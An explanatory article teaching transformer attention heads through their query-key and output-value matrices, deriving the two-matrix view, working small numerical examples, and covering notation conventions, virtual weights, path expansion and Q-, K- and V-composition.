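# Teaching attention heads through their query-key and output-value matrices

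## What an attention head computes and where the two-matrix view came from

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural-network design behind most modern language models, and each of its attention layers has several heads working in parallel. A head has four matrices of learned weights, called query, key, value and output, which textbooks usually present one after another. Multiplying them in pairs gives two larger matrices. The query-key matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix determines what it carries over from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed this two-matrix view to analyze how small language models work, and several courses now use it to teach transformers.

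### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used as the example in much of the teaching material, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A preceding space can change how a word is split. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is often one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

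The embedding matrix, $W_E$, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's embedding is its column, which in GPT-2 Small is a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends on the token's position, because attention otherwise couldn't distinguish a token in the first position from one in the fifth.

The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds a vector back. After any number of layers, the residual stream at a position equals its starting value plus everything those layers have added. Most of the algebra in the two-matrix view depends on the stream being a sum of these terms.

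GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* stresses that only attention moves information between positions, a point beginners often miss. The MLP layer and every other component process each position separately. If the third word of a sentence affects what the model predicts after the tenth, some attention head moved the information.

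At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. The model does this at every position at once, so a text of *n* tokens yields *n* predictions, each for the token that comes next.

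### Inside one head

Take two positions: a destination *i*, which attends, and a source *j*, to which it attends. Their residual vectors are $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head first computes a query from the destination and a key from the source:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j$$

Both matrices have 64 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 Small, or $d_{head} \times d_{model}$ in general, so each compresses a residual vector of 768 numbers into 64. The attention score is the dot product of the two short vectors, scaled down:

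$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

The scaling comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance equal to the number of components. With 64 components, a typical score would be around 8 in magnitude, large enough for the softmax to put nearly all its weight on one token. Dividing the scores by 8 brings their standard deviation back to 1.

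The program then applies the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the program replaces every score whose source comes after the destination with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. (Nanda explains that computing these scores and overwriting them is faster than skipping them.) The first token can attend only to itself. The softmax runs separately over each destination's remaining scores and produces the attention pattern *A*, a table with one row for each destination and one column for each source. Each row adds up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. It often puts it on the first token of the text, so a bright first column can be a sign that the head is idle.

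The other half of the head computes what to move:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

$W_V$ has the same shape as $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and produces a value vector of 64 numbers at each source. The head averages these vectors using the weights in row *i* of the pattern. $W_O$, with 768 rows and 64 columns, expands the average to a full-width vector $h_i$, which the model adds to the residual stream at the destination. Each of the four matrices has 49,152 entries, so each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads has just under 200,000 weights, not counting the small bias terms.

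Nanda illustrates the steps with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should continue with "Paris". A head might have a query at "in" that represents "the last token of a proper noun" and a key at "Tower" that marks that position as one. The score would then be high, nearly all the attention from "in" would go to "Tower", and the value carried over would represent "located in Paris". The example is invented, but it helps prevent the common mistake of thinking that a head moves only information about the token itself. The embedding of "Tower" contains nothing about Paris, so earlier layers had to combine "Eiffel" with "Tower" and add the location to the residual stream at that position before a head could move it to the position of "in". By the middle of a network, a position holds far more information than its own token.

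### What the usual presentation hides

A student who opens a transformer's code will not find these four matrices stored separately for each head. Programmers join the heads of a layer because a graphics processor handles one large multiplication faster than many small ones. GPT-2 even stores the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads in one block of 2,304 by 768 numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* describes the joined form for the output, which stacks the vectors $r$ from all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix.

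McCormick (2025), a writer of tutorials on language models, points to the confusion this causes. A single output matrix applied to all heads at once looks like a step that blends the heads with one another, and it does nothing of the kind. Cut the big matrix into blocks of 64 columns, one block for each head *h*, and the product falls apart into a sum:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

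Each head has its own output matrix and adds a full-width vector to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in the layer. This observation is older than the two-matrix view. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) describes the heads as having separate output projections whose results the layer sums.

Even with the heads separated, a query or a key means very little by itself. In a head with two dimensions, for example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 5. Building the same rotation into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in a GPT-2-style model would change the numbers in every query and key but leave the model's outputs exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect the seventh entry of a query vector to stand for anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues say that queries and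 keys have no privileged basis, and the same holds for values, because a rotation in $W_V$ can be undone in $W_O$. Nanda cautions that number formats and the usual training algorithm slightly favour the standard coordinates.

This makes teaching awkward, because the query, key and value vectors have the most memorable names, but a student can print them out and learn almost nothing from them. The attention score and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream stay the same under any such rotation. Both depend on the weight matrices only through the products of $W_Q$ with $W_K$ and $W_V$ with $W_O$.

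### Where the two-matrix view came from

Elhage and colleagues, a team of 25 at the AI company Anthropic, published their article on 22 December 2021. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights, much as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. An earlier project, the Distill Circuits thread, had attempted this for a vision model. The Anthropic team knew of nothing comparable for language models, so they began with the smallest ones they could make. These were transformers with zero, one or two attention layers, typically 12 heads per layer, and no MLP layers. GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers.

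The team left out the MLP layers for two reasons. Earlier work on vision models had not prepared researchers for attention, and the team had made much less progress on MLP layers. They call this omission a major weakness of the work. By their count, MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the two matrices describe at most the remaining third.

An attention head's computation can be written in many equivalent forms, and the form that runs fastest is unlikely to be the easiest for a person to understand. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest using the multiplied-out matrices to think about a model, though they say that running it this way would be "horribly inefficient".

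They also don't claim that the mathematics is new. They write that others had noted most of it before, openly or in passing, and single out Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), who derived the same structure of paths through a network in *Attention is not all you need*. That paper appeared in March 2021 and addresses a different problem, how a deep stack of attention layers behaves without MLP layers or skip connections, the links that let a residual stream pass a layer unchanged. Dong and colleagues show that the output collapses extremely quickly with depth towards a state in which every token has the same vector. To prove this, they combine each head's query and key weights into one matrix and its value and output weights into another, then expand the whole network into a sum over paths that each pass through one head per layer. They also remark that some of the multiplications mix tokens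 while the others act on each token alone.

Much of the algebra had therefore been published nine months earlier, to prove a theorem about depth. Elhage and colleagues claim its use in interpretability as their contribution, which seems fair. A student has more reason to be sceptical of that use than of the algebra. The algebra can be proved without training a transformer, but whether the two matrices reveal anything useful about a particular trained model is an empirical question.

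The article was a teaching document from early on, and came with a problem set and a series of videos. Its statement of contributions credits Neel Nanda with "major pedagogical improvements" to a draft by Chris Olah, who led the project. According to the same statement, the framework grew out of a year of conversations between Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Nanda and Olah, whose individual contributions can't be separated. Nanda later left Anthropic and wrote both the glossary quoted above and TransformerLens, a software library that loads open language models and exposes their internal vectors and weights. Much of the material a student finds on this subject therefore shares an author with the original article, so agreement between these sources is weaker confirmation than it looks.

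### Notation, and a warning about row vectors

From here on, all vectors are columns and matrices act on them from the left, as in the article by Elhage and colleagues. The query-key matrix is $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and the output-value matrix is $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The equations leave out bias terms, layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual vector before each layer reads it) and usually the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, all of which Elhage and colleagues also omit. Omitting biases is harmless because one can absorb them into the weights by adding a dimension that always equals 1. One can also fold layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies from position to position.

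Other sources write vectors as rows. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, say that the field's notation is not well standardised and that the row convention confuses mathematicians. TransformerLens uses rows, and its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* states that weight matrices multiply on the right. Each stored matrix is then the transpose of its counterpart in the column convention, and the products change accordingly.

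| | Column vectors | TransformerLens (row vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,257 | 50,257 × 768 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ (one head) | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| $W_O$ (one head) | 768 × 64 | 64 × 768 |
| $W_U$ | 50,257 × 768 | 768 × 50,257 |
| Query-key matrix | $W_Q^T W_K$ | $W_Q W_K^T$ |
| Output-value matrix | $W_O W_V$ | $W_V W_O$ |

The two query-key products are the same matrix, with the destination on the left in both, but the two output-value products are transposes of each other. The vocabulary also differs. In the article by Elhage and colleagues, "result" means the averaged value vector $r_i$, whereas Nanda uses it for the vector that comes out after $W_O$.

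The conventions are easy to mix up. Someone who types the column formula $W_Q^T W_K$ into TransformerLens gets a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 768 × 768 one, and no error message. Dong and colleagues, who also write vectors as rows, give this formula for their joint query-key matrix, although the shapes they state require $W_Q W_K^T$.

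## Deriving the query-key and output-value matrices

The derivation uses two rules of matrix algebra. A product of matrices is the same however we group it, and multiplying a weighted sum of vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector by the matrix and then taking the weighted sum. We can work with just one head because a layer only adds up the outputs of its heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the order of the heads therefore doesn't matter.

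### From four matrices to two

Start with the output side, and put the definition of the value vector into the formula for the head's output:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV} x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum, where it multiplies $W_V$ to give $W_{OV}$. A program averages the short value vectors and expands the average once. The last expression gives the same answer with more work, because it expands each value vector to full width before averaging. But it shows that the vector $W_{OV} x_j$ is what source *j* would contribute if a destination gave it all of its attention, and that this vector is the same for every destination. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, calls it the "message" of that token.

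Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once. Lay the residual vectors side by side as the columns of a table *x*. One can then transform each column separately, or mix the columns with one another. The symbol ⊗ combines the two operations: $A \otimes W$ means "mix the positions using the weights in *A*, and multiply each vector by *W*". The head's three steps become

$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

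where Id is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Reading from the right, the head computes the values, mixes them across positions and expands the result. What happens across positions doesn't interfere with what happens within each vector, so the entries to the left of each ⊗ multiply together, and so do the entries to the right. Readers who prefer ordinary matrices can stack $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ into one tall vector. $A \otimes W_{OV}$ is then a grid of blocks, and the block in row *i* and column *j* is $A_{ij} W_{OV}$.

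The scores take one line:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Transposing a product reverses its order, which puts $W_Q^T$ next to $W_K$. For the whole table the scores are $x^T W_Q^T W_K x$, and the scaling, mask and softmax follow as before. $W_{QK}$ takes two vectors and returns one number. Its entry in row *a* and column *b* is the weight on the product of coordinate *a* of the destination and coordinate *b* of the source, and the score is the sum of these weighted products.

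The equations no longer contain the query, key and value vectors. In general, the two products can't be merged further, because the softmax comes between them and a matrix can't be moved through an exponential.

### Two tokens, worked both ways

Take residual vectors with two coordinates and a head with one internal dimension, so that dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ means dividing by 1:

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

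The source is $x_1 = (1, 1)$ and the destination is $x_2 = (1, 0)$. The destination can also attend to itself, so it has two scores.

With the four separate matrices, the query at position 2 is 1 and the keys at positions 1 and 2 are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.389 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax gives weights of 7.389/8.389 and 1/8.389, or about 0.881 and 0.119. The values are 2 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 1 = 1.881. $W_O$ puts this number in the second coordinate, so the output is (0, 1.881).

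With the two products, the first step is to multiply the pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Then $x_2^T W_{QK} x_1 = 2$ and $x_2^T W_{QK} x_2 = 0$. These are the same scores as before, so they give the same weights. The messages are $W_{OV} x_1 = (0, 2)$ and $W_{OV} x_2 = (0, 1)$, and their weighted average is again (0, 1.881). The model adds this to the residual stream at position 2, which changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.881).

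The products are easier to interpret than the factors. $W_{QK}$ has only one non-zero entry, so the score is twice the destination's first coordinate times the source's second. Swapping the roles of the two vectors changes the score from 2 to 0, so a head can attend strongly in one direction and not in the other, even without a causal mask. $W_{OV}$ adds the source's two coordinates and writes the sum into the destination's second coordinate.

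The two routes agree for every input and every choice of weights, so the derivation can't establish what a trained head does. Even knowing $W_{QK}$ exactly wouldn't be enough, because the head's behavior also depends on the residual vectors it receives. If every residual vector in a model had a second coordinate of zero, the 2 in this matrix would have no effect and the head would spread its attention evenly.

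In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) similarly distinguishes capacity from usage. For models with rotary position encoding, Bento computes from $W_Q$ and $W_K$ how much a head's scores can vary with the distance between two tokens. If the result is zero, the scores provably do not depend on distance over the range sampled, whatever the text. A large result does not guarantee that the head uses position on a particular input.

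### Why the products matter more than the factors

Double $W_Q$ in the example to [2 0] and halve $W_K$ to [0 1]. The query is now 2 and the key at position 1 is now 1, but the score is still 2, and $W_{QK}$ has not changed at all. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, the same freedom covers the rotations mentioned earlier and every other invertible change of coordinates, including stretching and skewing. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrices *M* and *N*,

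$$(M W_Q)^T (M^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T W_K, \qquad (W_O N^{-1})(N W_V) = W_O W_V$$

where $M^{-T}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Whatever *M* does to the queries, its partner undoes in the keys, and *N* works the same way for values and outputs. *M* and *N* have 4,096 entries each. A GPT-2 Small head has 196,608 weights, so only about 4 per cent of its degrees of freedom are redundant in this way, but using them can change every entry of all four matrices.

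*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that two settings of the weights that compute the same function must have the same query-key and output-value products if all the weight matrices have full rank, no two heads in the layer have the same query-key product, and no output-value product is zero. Their factors can then differ only by invertible changes like those above. The condition on distinct heads is necessary because two heads with the same $W_{QK}$ have the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their output-value matrices affects the model. We could therefore move part of one matrix into the other without changing the function the layer computes.

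Key biases are also redundant in a GPT-2-style model. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to all of a destination's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. A key bias $b_K$ adds the same constant, $q_i \cdot b_K$, to every score in row *i*, so it has no effect on the attention pattern. If a student folds the biases into $W_{QK}$, some entries of the resulting matrix will therefore have no effect on the pattern either.

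The freedom in the factors can make measurements of them unreliable. Some methods for shrinking a model rank its heads by the size of the gradient, which is how fast the training loss changes as the weights change. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ halves the gradient for the first and doubles it for the second, although the model's outputs stay the same. Kim rescaled heads this way in several trained models, checked that the predictions hadn't changed, and ranked the heads again. In one sentiment classifier, the two rankings disagreed about four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one copy had an accuracy of 94.84 per cent and the other 50.92 per cent, which is about the same as guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, but Kim also proves that suitable rescalings can put the heads in any order, as long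 as the gradients aren't zero.

Training narrows the choice of factors somewhat. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) observes that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours some of the equivalent versions over others. In the example, the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ add up to 5. Rescaling the matrices to [√2 0] and [0 √2] keeps the product and lowers the total to 4, so weight decay would push towards that version. But rotations leave the total unchanged, so weight decay does not favour one rotated version over another.

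### Rank and cost

In GPT-2 Small, $W_{OV}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its output is computed from a value vector of only 64 numbers. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is therefore at most 64. The head can write to at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, and it discards whatever part of a source vector lies in the 704 or more dimensions that $W_V$ maps to zero. $W_{QK}$ also has rank at most 64. In the two-token example, both products have rank 1. The head can write only to the second coordinate, and because $W_V$ adds the coordinates, adding (1, −1) to a source vector does not change its message.

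A full 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two thin factors combined (98,304). Multiplying out both products for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would turn about 28 million numbers into 170 million without adding any information.

The difference in running time grows with the length of the text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) states that computing one head's scores for a text of *N* tokens takes on the order of $N^2 d_{head}$ operations, and that mixing the values takes the same. The merged form replaces $d_{head}$ with $d_{model}$, so for 1,024 tokens, one head's scores take about 805 million multiplications instead of 67 million. The merged form also uses more memory, as McCormick notes. When generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, and full-width replacements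 would take twelve times the space in GPT-2 Small.

Some recent models do partly merge weights when they run. In multi-head latent attention, the model stores one short compressed vector per token, which it would normally have to expand into keys. *TransMLA* (2025) describes multiplying the expansion matrix into the query weights instead, so that the model can compare queries directly with the compressed vectors. This is the same regrouping as above, but the merged matrix stays thin.

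Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the products in factored form wherever possible, even for analysis. To find the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$, for instance, one can instead compute $W_V W_O$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is only 64 × 64. In the example, $W_V W_O$ is the single number 1, and the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are 1 and 0. Factoring reduces computation much more for the vocabulary-sized versions of these matrices, which have about 50,000 rows and columns.

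### How independent the two matrices are

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as two "largely independent" processes. McCormick's tutorial quotes their summary but itself calls the processes independent, which is too strong. The two products share no weights, so replacing $W_{OV}$ with any other matrix doesn't change where the head attends, provided its input stays the same. But both products act on the same residual vectors, so changing a source vector can alter both the attention it receives and the message it sends.

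Elhage and colleagues defend the separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. With *A* fixed, $(A \otimes W_{OV})x$ is a linear function of *x*, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the contributions of different tokens add up. In their simplified models, which have no MLP layers or layer normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

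The two-token head shows what we miss by freezing the attention pattern, here at its original weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The table gives the second coordinate of the head's output at position 2 as $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ stays at (1, 0).

| $x_1$ | Pattern frozen | Pattern recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| (2, 2) | 3.642 | 3.946 |
| (2, 0) | 1.881 | 1.500 |

In the second row, doubling $x_1$ doubles its message in both columns. It also raises its score from 2 to 4, so the recomputed pattern gives it 98 per cent of the attention. In the third row, changing $x_1$ by (1, −1) has no effect on its message, so the frozen output stays the same. But its score drops to 0, so the recomputed head divides its attention equally and its output falls to 1.5. All of that change comes through $W_{QK}$, so an analysis with a frozen pattern would not show it.

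Researchers accept the same limitation when they freeze patterns in full-sized models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces how learned features affect one another. It holds the attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators constant, and replaces the MLP layers with a more tractable substitute. The direct effects it computes are exact for the frozen model but, as the paper acknowledges, leave out any influence features have on the patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) develops a separate method to explain the patterns themselves.

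Training links the two products more closely. How much a model gains from attending to a token depends on what the head would do with it, and $W_{OV}$ can learn only from tokens that receive some attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, studied this in a model with one attention layer. Each of their artificial sequences belonged to one of four classes and mixed tokens that revealed its class with tokens common to all four. They trained four versions of the model, storing each product either as a pair of factors or as a single matrix. All four versions predicted the next token almost perfectly, but they attended differently. The version that factored both products often predicted correctly while giving little attention to the tokens that revealed the class.

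To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the output-value side. The factored form, with separate $W_V$ and $W_O$, reached nearly zero loss with a share of just 0.2, and beyond about 0.4 sharper attention soon had little more to add. The single merged matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention stayed useful for longer. The two forms differ because a gradient step on $W_O$ depends on the current $W_V$, and vice versa, while a step on the merged matrix has no such dependence. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a similar result for the query-key side of a simplified attention layer without a softmax, where merged and separate weights can follow markedly different paths in training.

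So the factored and merged forms are interchangeable in a trained model but not during training. How fast the query-key weights learn relative to the output-value weights also matters. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised the learning rate of the query-key weights, attention moved towards the informative tokens in all four versions, with no loss of accuracy. They report similar changes on real text, including a hate-speech dataset in which people had marked the relevant words.

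## Virtual weights and the three ways heads combine

In the first layer of a transformer, the residual vectors a head receives are just embeddings. From the second layer on, they also contain what earlier heads wrote, so a later head can use information that an earlier one moved. Multiplying matrices across layers gives the strength of each connection, and expanding the whole model gives the routes from the input tokens to the output.

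### Virtual weights

Suppose an early component writes to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O^1$, and a later component reads through an input matrix $W_I^2$. (The superscripts number the components and are not powers.) If the early component's internal vector is *a*, the later one receives

$$W_I^2\,(W_O^1 a + \text{everything else}) = W_I^2 W_O^1\, a + W_I^2\,(\text{everything else})$$

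Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ virtual weights. It connects the two components directly, although the model stores no such matrix.

Layers in between only add terms to "everything else", so the product is the same whether the two components are in adjacent layers or ten layers apart. A layer in between can cancel the early output by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The cancellation appears as a separate term and doesn't change the virtual weights.

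For two heads in GPT-2 Small, the virtual weights between the first head's output and the second head's keys are $W_K^2 W_O^1$, a 64 × 64 matrix. In a smaller example, the two-token head from the previous section writes only to the second coordinate of the residual stream. If a later head has $W_K = [0 \;\; 3]$, the virtual weight between the two is 3. With $W_K = [3 \;\; 0]$ it is 0, so the later head's keys don't depend on what the first head wrote.

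The residual stream is hard to interpret directly because it carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the ratio is 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues give this as a major reason for using virtual weights to separate the connections between layers.

### One layer: a direct path and one term per head

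The simplest model has no layers between the embedding and the unembedding. Its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to each token, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Now add one attention layer and no MLP layer. The layer passes its input through unchanged and adds the output of each head *h*, so the model as a whole is a product of three factors:

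$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor for each stage of the model into a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the logits. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms. The first is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and again depends only on the present token. Each of the others passes through one head.

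The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is the head's full OV circuit. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *c* and column *b* is the amount the head adds to the logit of token *c* when it attends only to token *b*.

Putting embeddings into the formula for the attention score gives the full QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$. Its entry in row *a* and column *b* is the attention score from a destination with token *a* to a source with token *b*. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each full circuit has about 2.5 billion entries but a rank of at most 64. The source token matters in both circuits, the destination token only in the first layer's full QK circuit, and the predicted token only in the full OV circuit.

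Elhage and colleagues use "QK circuit" for the vocabulary-sized matrix, while Nanda uses it for $W_{QK}$ and calls the larger matrix the "full QK circuit".

The formulas also assume that the stream starts with token embeddings alone. This was true of the models Elhage and colleagues trained, which added position information only when computing queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream itself, so a first-layer score there has four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A head that always attends to the previous token relies mainly on the position-with-position part.

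A large entry in an expanded matrix may not reflect anything useful the model learned, even in a one-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. About 2.1 million embedding and unembedding weights determine all of the nearly 17 million token-to-token entries in its direct path, so training can't set each entry independently. The largest direct-path entry for the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this entry, and whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

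This model did have an MLP layer, which the researchers replaced with more interpretable units before expanding all the connections. The expansion turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the usual unit of prediction loss. Size alone was a poor guide to a virtual weight's usefulness, because large weights were sometimes harmful.

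### Two layers: 169 paths

A second attention layer adds another bracket to the product:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Each path takes one term from each bracket. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer: 12 heads, or the skip connection. Dong and colleagues treat the skip connection as a head numbered 0, whose pattern and weight matrix are both the identity. That makes 13 × 13 = 169 paths:

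- 1 direct path, $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E$, which skips both layers.
- 24 paths through a single head, $A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$, with 12 from each layer.
- 144 paths through a head in each layer, $(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$.

The first 25 terms have the same form as in a one-layer model. But the patterns of the second-layer heads no longer follow from the full QK circuit alone, because those heads compute their scores from a stream that the first layer has changed. The expansion of the logits doesn't show this dependence, because it treats each $A^{h_2}$ as given.

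### Query, key and value composition

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a chapter of the Bau Lab's course notes, distinguishes them by whether the later head reads the residual stream through its query, key or value matrix. Nanda adds that queries come from the destination token's residual vector, while keys and values come from the source token's.

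| | Virtual weights | Where the later head reads | What changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_Q^2 W_O^1$ | Destination | Where it attends |
| K-composition | $W_K^2 W_O^1$ | Source | Where it attends |
| V-composition | $W_V^2 W_O^1$ | Source | What it moves |

In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the head's key at "Tower" depends on K-composition and its value there on V-composition. For Q-composition, Nanda changes the prompt to "The Eiffel Tower is located in". An earlier component can detect that "located" came just before "in" and write to the stream at "in" that a location should come next. A later head can then use this information in its query. One earlier output can contribute in more than one of these ways.

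The definitions specify exactly which matrix does the reading, but they are less precise about when heads compose. Every later head reads a stream that contains every earlier head's output, so in a trained model the virtual weights are almost never exactly zero. Nanda calls composition a "somewhat fuzzy concept" and reserves the term for cases where the earlier output is a significant part of what the later component uses.

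### Why V-composition makes a virtual head

Let a first-layer head have pattern $A^1$ and matrix $W_{OV}^1$, and write $e_k$ for the embedding at position *k*. The head writes $\sum_k A^1_{jk} W_{OV}^1 e_k$ at position *j*. A second-layer head then moves some of that to position *i*:

$$\sum_j A^2_{ij}\, W_{OV}^2 \sum_k A^1_{jk}\, W_{OV}^1 e_k = \sum_k \Big(\sum_j A^2_{ij} A^1_{jk}\Big) W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1 e_k$$

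The sum in brackets is the entry in row *i* and column *k* of the matrix product $A^2 A^1$. So the result has the same form as the output of a single head, with pattern $A^2 A^1$ and output-value matrix $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Each row of $A^2 A^1$ still adds up to 1, and no position gets information from a later one. The output-value matrix expands to $W_O^2 (W_V^2 W_O^1) W_V^1$, with the virtual weights in parentheses. If they are zero, the virtual head contributes nothing.

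Suppose both heads attend to the previous token with weight 0.8 and to the present token with weight 0.2. For three tokens, the third row of $A^2 A^1$ is

$$0.8 \times (0.8,\; 0.2,\; 0) + 0.2 \times (0,\; 0.8,\; 0.2) = (0.64,\; 0.32,\; 0.04)$$

The virtual head takes 64 per cent of its input from two tokens back, although neither head attends there. Elhage and colleagues often found heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this. They also imagine more abstract combinations. One head might attend to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, and together they would attend to the subject of the previous clause.

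Virtual heads can't be changed independently, though. In the two-layer model, each first-layer head is part of 12 of the 144 virtual heads, so changing its weights changes all 12.

Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a virtual head, because their effect passes through the softmax. Suppose a destination has two possible sources, and K-composition raises the first source's score from 0 to 2. That source's share of the attention rises from 0.50 to 0.88 if the other's score is 0, but only from 0.02 to 0.12 if the other's score is 4. The effect of the same increase depends on what else is in the text, and no fixed matrix applied to the source can reproduce that. The increase also changes how much the head moves from both sources, including information that the earlier head didn't contribute.

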